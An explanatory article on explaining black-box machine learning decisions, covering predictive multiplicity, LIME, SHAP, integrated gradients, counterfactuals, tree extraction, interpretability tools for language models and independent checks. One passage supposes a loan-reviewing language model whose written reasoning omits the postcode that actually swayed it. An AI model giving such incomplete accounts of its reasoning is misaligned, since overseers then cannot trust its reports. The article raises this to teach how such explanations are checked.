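# Explaining black-box machine learning decisions and checking them by independent methods

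## Why a neural network's decision is hard to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain how a machine learning system reached its output. Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay can give an algorithm its records of past loans, and the algorithm produces a formula that turns a new application into a prediction. The most accurate formulas for images, speech and text are neural networks, which are also among the hardest to understand. A doctor or loan officer who has to act on a network's prediction can see the input and the output. The steps in between are ordinary arithmetic, but there are so many of them, and each means so little on its own, that nobody can follow how they lead to the prediction. Researchers call such a model a black box.

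Someone who has to act on a model's decision can get two kinds of help. One is an explanation of the decision, which a separate procedure produces afterwards. The other is a second judgement of the same case, made without relying on the model, for example by applying written rules, running another model or asking a colleague. The two are easy to confuse, although an explanation is about the model and a second judgement is about the case.

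### A network with nine numbers

A *model* is a formula with adjustable numbers. Its inputs are *features*, which are measurable facts about a case, such as a person's income. Most of the adjustable numbers are *weights*, which set how strongly one quantity affects the next quantity in the calculation, and a few are constants. *Training* is the search for values for these numbers that bring the formula's outputs close to known outcomes.

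Take an invented lending network with two features, income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of euros. Between the inputs and the output sit two *hidden units*. Each one multiplies the features by weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, income − debt − 2)
- unit 2 = max(0, 2 × debt − income)
- score = 2 × unit 1 − unit 2 − 1

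The bank lends if the score is above zero. The network has nine adjustable numbers: four weights between features and units, two between units and score, and three constants, one of which is zero here.

An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €20,000. For unit 1 the sum is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the unit passes on zero. For unit 2 it is 4 − 3 = 1. The score is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the bank refuses. Here she is beside three similar applicants:

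| Income | Debt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | €20,000 | 0 | 1 | −2 | refuse |
| €40,000 | €20,000 | 0 | 0 | −1 | refuse |
| €30,000 | €10,000 | 0 | 0 | −1 | refuse |
| €40,000 | €10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lend |

Anyone can check this by hand, so a network of this size is hardly a black box. But it already has the features that make larger networks hard to explain.

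### Where the difficulty comes from

The first applicant asks whether her income or her debt led to her rejection. Earning €10,000 more would raise her score by one point, and so would paying off €10,000 of debt, but doing both would raise it by three. The extra point comes from the combination, so whether income gets credit for one point or two depends on which change is made first. Features in a neural network commonly interact like this, and any method that gives each feature a single number needs a convention for dividing up the joint effect. Shapley values are the best-known one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay on how to judge explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that heat maps over an input assume that its parts contribute independently of one another. They report this as an assumption that researchers use, without endorsing it. It is false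 for the lending network, where the effect of income depends on debt.

The information is also spread across the hidden units, neither of which stands for income or for debt. Somebody with an income of €50,000 and a debt of €30,000 produces the same pair of unit values as the first applicant, zero and one, so nobody could tell the two people apart from the units alone. In large networks the mixing goes much further. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis about language models, the networks behind chatbots. Under this hypothesis, a network holds more internal features (patterns that correspond to concepts) than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. Naming a neuron after one concept that activates it therefore leaves out the others.

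An auditor can also read any weight in the network but has no specification to check it against. If a programmer writes a rule that refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40 percent of income, a tester can compare the code with that description and find a mistake. The −2 in unit 1 has no such description. In a real network, training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts all of them in whatever direction reduces the error on past cases. The individual values need not mean anything. For example, doubling the three numbers that feed unit 1 and cutting that unit's weight in the score from 2 to 1 would leave every possible applicant's score unchanged.

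Finally, more than one model usually fits the data. The rule "lend if income exceeds debt by more than €25,000" gives the same four decisions as the network in the table, so those four applicants alone provide no reason to prefer either model. But if a fifth person applied with an income of €80,000 and a debt of €50,000, the bank would lend under the rule and refuse under the network, which gives a score of −1.

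The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that there is "often a multitude of different descriptions", meaning models, with about the same minimum error rate (quoted in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where the competing models make conflicting predictions, which matter most to applicants.

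How often near-best networks conflict varies a lot in practice. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in pools of 100. The networks in a pool had the same design and data and differed only in random factors: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, which units were switched off during training, or all three. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, average accuracy was about 86 percent, and accuracy within a pool varied by only a fraction of a percentage point. Yet on up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks gave different answers.

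That figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it is, because a single dissenter among as many as 100 networks is enough to make an image count as disputed. Any two networks that are each wrong 14 percent of the time can differ on at most 28 percent of the images. On an easier set of clothing pictures, the disputed share was typically below 20 percent. It is more troubling for anyone who wants an explanation that, even when two networks gave the same answer, methods that score each input feature for its share in the output often picked out different features for the two. On the tabular data sets, the overlap in these features was generally lowest when the networks' starting weights differed. Apicella and colleagues do not conclude that the networks work differently inside, and they note that different scoring methods also give different results for the same network.

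Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, report a milder result. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy. The alternatives were point systems with whole-number weights, not neural networks. The weights varied widely between models, but two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91 percent of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of the 1,881 people in the test, which leaves more than 500 people for whom at least one model disagreed with the others. The disagreements clustered near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as a guarantee that progress in rehabilitation never raises a score, may have narrowed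 the pool of models.

The count also depends on how the models are trained. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure conflict for one person as the share of near-best models that give the minority decision, from 0 for unanimity to 0.5 for an even split. They built artificial data in which half the cases were in effect coin tosses, then trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample. The trees mostly agreed and missed much of the conflict. Just 200 trees, each trained on a fresh resampling of the data, came far closer to the true level of conflict. A developer who only reruns training with new random seeds will probably underestimate how arbitrary some decisions are.

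Unlike the other sources, multiplicity remains even when the model is readable. All 78 of Singh and Castillo's models are readable. An applicant can understand why one model produced a refusal and still ask why the bank chose that model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) considers a loan that one model denies and an equally accurate one would approve, and argues that the applicant may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective.

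### Opacity and secrecy

Often the owner of a model also will not show it to people, and from outside this second obstacle looks the same as the first. The version of RisCanvi that Catalonia uses is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of 43 features that a standard formula turns into a probability. Singh and Castillo note that the scoring rules of such tools are typically not visible to the prisoners or to the staff who assess them. If the weights were published, a statistician could work out any prisoner's score on a calculator.

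A large neural network remains hard to understand even after it is published. Developers have released the complete weights of many language models, but those models are still as unreadable to their makers as to everyone else. A simple formula that is kept secret is not a black box in this technical sense, because the obstacle to understanding it is legal or commercial. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by some fifty researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add that opacity depends on who is looking. Programmers may be unable to follow the computation, a specialist may find no known science behind it, and a lay user may have no common-sense grasp of it.

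### Two questions about one refusal

The bank could show the applicant with €30,000 of income and €20,000 of debt the model's arithmetic: unit 1 gave zero, unit 2 gave one, and the score came to −2. This would be a complete and exact account of what the model did, but it wouldn't establish whether she would have repaid. She may have signed a contract for a better job last week, which none of the model's features record.

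Suppose instead that the bank doesn't examine the network but gives her file to an experienced loan officer, who goes through her bank statements and also decides against the loan. The bank then has some reason to think the refusal is right, though not proof, since the officer and the network could both be wrong for the same reason. The bank still doesn't know how the network produced its score, which might depend on a typing error in the debt field.

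The first question, what the model did, concerns *faithfulness*, or how closely an explanation describes the model's actual working. The second, whether the output is right, calls for *corroboration*, or support from a method that did not produce the output. Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They insist that wrong outputs need explaining as much as right ones, so a person's idea of the correct answer is no guide to whether an explanation is faithful. They also imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting errors, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer. An explanation can therefore help users judge whether an output is right without showing what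 the model did.

Leonelli (2026) observes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a list of influential features does not show whether a prediction fits what experts in the domain know. A faithful explanation can still help expose an error. If it shows that the network received a debt of €20,000 when the true figure is €2,000, the bank has good reason to doubt the output. But the bank can notice the discrepancy only if it knows the true figure from another source.

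Explanations of a large model's decisions are hard to verify because nobody can observe the model's "reasoning" directly and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers rely on proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and can give different verdicts across tasks and models. Checking the decision itself is also hard. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

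An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each output, like a short list of rules or a score that adds up points. Some researchers hold that such models should replace black boxes wherever the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of interpretability should themselves be tested. Researchers thought attention mechanisms, network components that weight the words of a text, were inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this.

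A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output, produced afterward by a separate procedure. It may be a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its share in the result, or a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the black box. The €25,000 rule above could serve as a surrogate for the lending network, since it matches the network's decisions for all four applicants in the table, but it gives the wrong answer for the fifth applicant.

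An *independent check* is a separate method that judges the same case or output. "Independent" describes how people built the check, so they still have to measure how often it errs on the same cases as the model.

A common measure for comparing the performance of these models is *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gave risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two borrowers who defaulted, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who repaid. The defaulter has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC summarizes performance over a whole set of cases, so it does not show how the model works or whether any one applicant's score is right.

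### From rule-based systems to language models

The decisions of the earliest AI systems for expert tasks were easier to explain. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, because those rules were the program. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. According to Afroogh and colleagues, explainable AI became a formal research field in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on the black-box problem and brought post-hoc methods such as LIME into the mainstream. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the same year. Afroogh and colleagues read that law as containing a right to explanation, which other scholars dispute, but it did give companies a reason to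 take an interest in explainable AI.

Since then, researchers have developed explanation methods faster than they have agreed on what the methods are for. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, and 11 percent formally defined the goal. These figures are approximate because the language model matched the team's own answers in 88 percent of a small sample. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Most had found them helpful, but 44 percent said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

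Large language models now raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Leonelli reports that public offices, lawyers and hospitals use them. Nobody can replace one with a decision tree, and according to Moshkovitz and colleagues, no one knows how to build an interpretable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

Those tools can work on a small scale. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal features indicated that one associated with Texas became active before the answer "Austin" appeared. When the researchers suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence about how the model got to its answer, but checking whether the answer is correct requires a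 separate source, such as an atlas.

Even here, the researchers drew their map from an easier-to-read substitute network trained to imitate the original, so the explanation holds for the original only as far as the imitation is accurate. Changing the original and watching its output reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it. Analyzing a single prompt also took a great deal of human effort, and Šekrst and Geld describe a production model as having millions of internal features and handling billions of uses a day.

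## How explanations are produced after a decision

Post-hoc methods explain a finished model without changing it, so its accuracy stays the same. Most of them don't need the model's weights. They run the model on inputs the user chooses and record the outputs, so the same software works on any type of model, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees. This flexibility is the best argument for post-hoc methods and probably explains much of their popularity.

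Users can easily pick an explanation method without looking at what it computes. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 24 had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. Eighteen people had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. But two techniques can give different numbers for the same decision, even when neither has a bug, because they measure different things about the model.

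### A simple model around one case

Even a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum in the close neighbourhood of a single case. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Describe the case in simplified inputs that a person can read, such as which words a text contains or which patches make up a photograph.
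2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum with only a few features, say ten, to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, if *f* is the black box and *g* the surrogate, step 5 looks for the *g* that minimizes the sum over all copies *z* of

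π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) = exp(−distance² / σ²).

The user sets σ, the width of the neighbourhood, and this choice can change how important each input seems. Very close to the applicant with €30,000 of income and €20,000 of debt, the lending network's score is exactly income − 2 × debt − 1. A narrow neighbourhood therefore gives coefficients of +1 for income and −2 for debt, so debt seems to matter twice as much as income. If the copies are instead the four applicants in the earlier table, all with equal weight, the best fit is +1.5 and −1.5, and the two seem to matter equally. Neither answer is a mistake, because the effect of debt changes with distance from the applicant. Paying off her first €5,000 of debt would raise her score by a point, but paying off the next €5,000 would not change it.

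The simplified inputs also limit what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of important patches can't explain that label, because the tone is in all of them. The copies are also random, so a second run can produce a different explanation of the same decision. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, try to reduce this variation by choosing the copies near the case where the surrogate's predictions are still most uncertain, and they report a margin of error with each coefficient. They also prove that the information gained grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, so the early copies provide most of it.

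In some cases, LIME has exposed a defect that ordinary testing missed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A person still had to notice that the words were irrelevant, but anyone who could read the explanation could do that.

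### Dividing the credit among the inputs

LIME describes how the output varies around a case. Shapley values divide up a gap: the model gave this applicant one score and some reference case another, and each feature gets a share of the difference. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the features are the players. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *M* features, the share of feature *i* is

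φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output moves when *i* arrives, and average over all possible orders.

In the lending network, earning more and owing less together add an extra point, which an explanation could credit to either income or debt. Shapley values split it equally, so each feature gets 1.5 of the three points.

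The averaging also discards information, as an example with two invented banks shows. Both banks use two inputs, whether an applicant's income is high and whether their debt is low, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The strict bank lends only if both inputs are 1, while the lenient bank lends if at least one is. An output of 1 means a loan and 0 means a refusal. The applicant has 1 on both inputs, and the baseline applicant has 0 on both.

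| Order | Strict bank: income | Strict bank: debt | Lenient bank: income | Lenient bank: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Debt first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The applicant gets the same explanation from both banks. But if she loses her high income, the strict bank will turn her down and the lenient one will still lend. The attributions correctly divide the gap between 0 and 1 among the inputs, but she can't use them to predict what happens when one input changes.

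A different baseline would have given the two banks different attributions. Suppose the baseline is a population in which half the people have high income and, independently, half have low debt. The strict bank lends to a quarter of them, and the applicant's attributions are 0.375 each for income and debt. The lenient bank lends to three quarters, and her attributions are 0.125 each. The match at 0.5 therefore depends on both the model and the baseline, and a user can't interpret attributions without knowing the baseline.

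Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP, now one of the most widely used explanation methods. They considered every method that explains an output as a base value plus one number per feature, and listed three properties they wanted:

- The numbers and the base value add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
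- If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three. Computing them exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP is a shortcut that runs LIME's regression with different weights on the sets. A set of *s* known features gets the weight (*M* − 1) / [*C*(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)], where *C*(*M*, *s*) is the number of sets of that size. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb, but with these weights the regression coefficients are the Shapley values.

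The proof that only one solution exists takes *v* as given, so the user still has to choose *v*. A model with 30 inputs has no built-in way to run on only 12 of them, and the user must decide how to fill in the other 18. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares ways to do this and finds that they give "very different results". Three methods are common.

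Some methods explain a decision by comparing the case with a single baseline case. Setting every feature to zero is a popular choice of baseline, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If the baseline is an average person, height gets an attribution of zero for anyone of average height, however heavily the model relies on it.

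Another way to handle missing values is to draw them from background data without regard to the known ones, then average the model's outputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the standard SHAP software does this. The resulting inputs can describe people who could not exist, such as a toddler with a mortgage.

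The remaining option is to draw the missing values only from cases that resemble the known part. This avoids unrealistic cases like the toddler, but correlated features now share credit, even if the model ignores one of them. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features, and this approach gave the seven unused features non-zero attributions. The approach also requires the user to know how the features depend on one another, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes is typically unknown and has to be estimated.

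A method that gives unused features zero credit is better for auditing what the formula uses. Letting unused features share credit is reasonable when the question is what can be inferred about the likely output from a known fact. Much of the disagreement over which version is right seems to come from people having different questions in mind.

Günther and colleagues describe a way that any version of SHAP can be misread. A doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient, and values near zero for patients aged 53, might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at 53. That follows only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes separately. In one of their examples, the SHAP values rose with age among similar patients, but the model's prediction for the patient in question fell when they raised the age and held everything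 else fixed.

The argument for SHAP is that its values add up to the whole difference between the model's output for a case and the reference output, and that it uses the same rule for every case and every model.

### Following the gradient back to the pixels

A photograph has too many pixels to switch off in every combination, but anyone with access to a neural network's weights can use a faster method. It relies on the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to make saliency maps. They computed the gradient of the network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. This takes a single backward pass through the network, an operation already used in training. Each pixel's brightness on the map is the size of its gradient, or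 the largest of the three channels' gradients for colour pictures. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

A saliency map is computed directly from the network, without a baseline, random copies or a surrogate, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input. For an applicant with €30,000 of income and €12,000 of debt, both hidden units of the lending network output zero. Her score is −1, so the bank refuses her, and the gradient is zero for both income and debt. Reading the gradient as a measure of importance would imply that neither had anything to do with the refusal.

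Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to deal with such flat spots. The user picks a baseline *x*′, and the method follows the straight line from there to the actual input *x*, collecting gradients on the way:

attribution of input *i* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × the average gradient for *i* along the line.

If the baseline is the approved applicant with €40,000 of income and €10,000 of debt, the score falls from 1 to −1 along the line, and the attributions are −1.67 for income and −0.33 for debt. They add up to the two-point drop, as this method guarantees. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

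The user again chooses the baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture, on which the network's score should be close to zero. The formula then gives black pixels no credit, because they don't differ from the baseline, which is a problem if the task is to recognize a black cat.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it determines the output along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit. In the paper that proposes integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

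*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at a coarser scale. It takes gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network has combined pixels into larger patterns, and produces a heat map of regions. It can show that the network relied on the upper left of an X-ray, but not which lines there it relied on.

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

A refused loan applicant may care less about how much each feature contributed to the decision than about what would get her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her what would. A counterfactual explanation gives new values for some named features and states the output the model would return if everything else stayed the same. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured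 it.

To find one, a computer searches for a new case *x*′ that minimizes

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − target)² + distance(*x*, *x*′).

The first term pulls the output towards the target and the second keeps the new case close to the real one. The search raises λ until the output is close enough. Runs from different random starting points can produce different new cases, which gives the applicant several options.

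The user decides what counts as close. The applicant with €30,000 of income and €20,000 of debt would get her loan from the lending network if she earned just over €45,000 or owed just under €5,000. Either way, the change is just over €15,000. If the distance is the sum of squared changes, the search returns about €7,500 more income and €7,500 less debt. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each absolute change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged. If incomes vary more than debts among the bank's customers, the search will return a higher income.

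A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for changes that would lower a good student's prediction to the average. With raw squared distances, the search changed the student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible. With their preferred distance, it left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score from 48 to 32.4. For two Black students with below-average predictions, the counterfactuals raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that race affected those predictions. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

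Counterfactuals do distinguish the two invented banks. The strict bank's customer learns that the bank would have refused her the loan if her income had been low or her debt had been high, while the lenient bank's customer learns that hers would have refused only if both had been true.

A counterfactual explanation guarantees a different decision only for the exact values it gives. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old woman with $4,000 in her account, whose bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She takes two years to save the money, assuming that being 34 won't matter and that $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. Both assumptions can be wrong if the model is complicated. The provider can inspect the model and state when the advice holds. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, Günther and colleagues could promise one applicant that savings above 100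 marks would be enough as long as the applicant did not open a checking account, but they warned that a change of job might alter the result.

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They say this doesn't require the public to understand a network's inner workings or companies to publish their formulas. For example, an applicant who sees the wrong income in an explanation knows what to dispute.

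### Copying the whole model into a tree

An auditor who must approve a model before anyone uses it can't read an explanation for every future case. A global surrogate gives the auditor one readable model that imitates the black box for all inputs. Craven and Shavlik's mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds the surrogate as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction.

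TREPAN first replaces the true outcome of every training case with the network's output, because the tree is meant to copy the network, mistakes included. It then finds the question that best separates the network's "yes" cases from its "no" cases, divides the cases accordingly and repeats this on each branch. Each split leaves fewer training cases per branch, so TREPAN generates new cases that fit the branch and has the network label them. Craven and Shavlik used at least 1,000 cases for every question. The algorithm next splits the branch where the tree and the network disagree on the most cases, and it stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

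On four tasks, decision trees extracted from neural networks agreed with the networks on 86 to 96 percent of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5 percent of the time and the extracted tree 81.8 percent, and the two agreed on 94.1 percent of patients. For the other 5.9 percent, the tree explains a decision the network did not make.

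Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a similar method on any kind of model. They first estimate how the real inputs are distributed and draw the invented cases from that estimate. More cases made the extracted trees more alike. Among ten trees extracted from one diabetes model, two trees shared on average 52 percent of their questions when each question was based on 2,000 cases, and 67 percent when it was based on 20,000. On a prostate cancer data set, the tree matched the black box more closely than the black box matched the true outcomes, with F1 scores of 0.900 and 0.749. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect match.

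### What a language model writes and what it computes

Some of these methods also work on language models. For example, a user can delete words from a prompt and see how the probability of the answer changes. A language model can also generate an explanation of its own answer, and researchers have built tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Moshkovitz and colleagues count both as post-hoc methods.

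Written explanations usually take the form of a chain of thought, in which the model works through a problem in text before it answers. A language model generates one word or part of a word at a time, based on everything already written, so these steps can affect the answer, and "post-hoc" is not quite the right name for them. A justification that a user requests after the answer can't have affected it.

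While producing either kind of text, the model has access to the prompt, the words so far and the internal values it computed from them. Ordinary training does not force it to report those values accurately. Suppose a bank has a language model review loan files, and an applicant's postcode makes the model more likely to reject the application. The written reasoning could discuss income and debt without mentioning the postcode, and a reader who sees only the text would not know that the postcode had an effect. Rerunning the file with a different postcode would reveal it.

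The user decides whether to ask for reasoning before or after the answer and how to word the request. The same prompt can produce several different arguments, so the user also decides how many samples to take. Written reasoning requires no special tools, and anyone can read it. Readers can check any sum or factual claim in it against another source.

Tools that read a model's internal activity require access to its weights. In one common design, the sparse autoencoder, researchers train a second network to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features out of a very large set. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "Texas". The name is an inference from those passages, and the researchers choose the layer, the number of features and the passages.

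The natural language autoencoders that Šekrst and Geld discuss produce sentences instead of a list of named features. One network turns a snapshot of the model's activity into text, and another tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the text probably preserved much of the information in the snapshot. But the model may not have used that information to reach its answer, which is why Šekrst and Geld's title says that these tools identify but do not explain.

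Such tools are appealing because they may detect information that is missing from a model's written reasoning. In the loan example, a feature for the applicant's neighbourhood might be active while the written reasoning mentions only money. An auditor would have to suppress that feature and run the application again to find out whether it contributed to the refusal, as researchers did with the Texas feature in Claude Haiku 3.5.

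## How an independent check on a decision is built

The rule "lend if income exceeds debt by more than €25,000" appeared earlier as a possible surrogate for the lending network. If a statistician fits that rule to the network's own decisions, a match between the two shows only that the rule copies the network well. If she instead fits it to records of which past borrowers repaid, without ever running the network, a match is some evidence that the decision is right. The formula is identical in both cases, so readers can tell whether it is a surrogate or a check only if they know what data it was fitted to.

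### Rules shown beside a prediction

*Automatically explaining machine learning prediction results* (Luo, 2016) used one model to make predictions and another to explain them. The task was to predict which patients would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within a year, given three years of their medical records. The data covered 9,948 patients in the United States, 1,904 of whom were diagnosed. Luo made the predictions with the winning model from a public competition on these data. It combines eight boosted regression tree models and four random forests, each of which is a large collection of decision trees, so nobody can follow how it reaches an answer.

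The second model is a list of if-then rules that software learned from the patient records, without using the first model's outputs. One rule predicts a diagnosis within a year if, in the past three years, the patient had a prescription for an ACE inhibitor (a drug mainly for high blood pressure and heart failure) and their highest body mass index (BMI) was at least 35.

Each rule has two scores. Its *support* is the share of all patients who meet its conditions and get the diagnosis. Its *confidence* is the share of patients meeting its conditions who get the diagnosis. If 40 patients in 1,000 meet a rule's conditions and 24 of those 40 get the diagnosis, the support is 2.4 percent and the confidence is 60 percent. Luo required a support of at least 1 percent, a confidence of at least 50 percent and no more than four conditions. The 50 percent minimum is well above the share of all patients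 who got the diagnosis, which was 19 percent.

Far too many rules passed these thresholds for anyone to read, so Luo cut the list in stages:

| Stage | Rules left |
|---|---|
| Learn rules from the features that the first model uses | 178,814 |
| Drop a rule if a more general one has higher confidence | 16,193 |
| Drop a rule if a more general one has confidence at most 10 percentage points lower | 2,601 |
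| Drop rules with conditions that a diabetes specialist did not consider clinically meaningful | 415 |

The specialist then read the remaining 415 and kept them all. Two other doctors each judged about 98 percent of them clinically meaningful.

When the first model flags a patient, the software shows a few of the rules the patient matches, along with suggested interventions, such as a weight loss programme. Luo tested this on patients whose records were not used to build either model. Of the patients the first model correctly flagged, 87.4 percent matched at least one rule. Those with a match matched about 42 rules on average, most of them near-duplicates.

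The rules depend on the first model only through the list of features it uses, so they can't show how it combined those features. If a hospital replaced that model with a coin toss, a patient with a BMI of 36 and an ACE inhibitor prescription whom the coin flagged would get exactly the same rule, with the same confidence. Luo presents the method as a way to explain the first model's predictions, but the rules are better called *justifications*. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what AI researchers can learn from the social sciences, uses that word for reasons why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made.

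The specialist's review makes the rules even less useful as a description of the model, because the specialist approves only rules that make medical sense. If the first model had learned something absurd, the approved rules would not show it. Models trained on pneumonia records, for example, once learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The rules don't identify causes either. A prescription for an ACE inhibitor predicts diabetes because the people who get it tend to have other conditions that go along with diabetes. *Blood pressure lowering and risk of new-onset type 2 diabetes* (Nazarzadeh, Bidel and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 randomized trials and found that ACE inhibitors reduce the risk of developing type 2 diabetes by about 16 percent compared with a placebo. A patient who stopped taking the drug because of the rule could end up at higher risk.

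The rules are more useful as a check on the prediction. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a model's empirical track record is what justifies believing it, however the model is organized internally. A rule's confidence is also a track record, but of the rule rather than the model. The doctor learns from a match that at least half of the past patients with these features went on to get the diagnosis.

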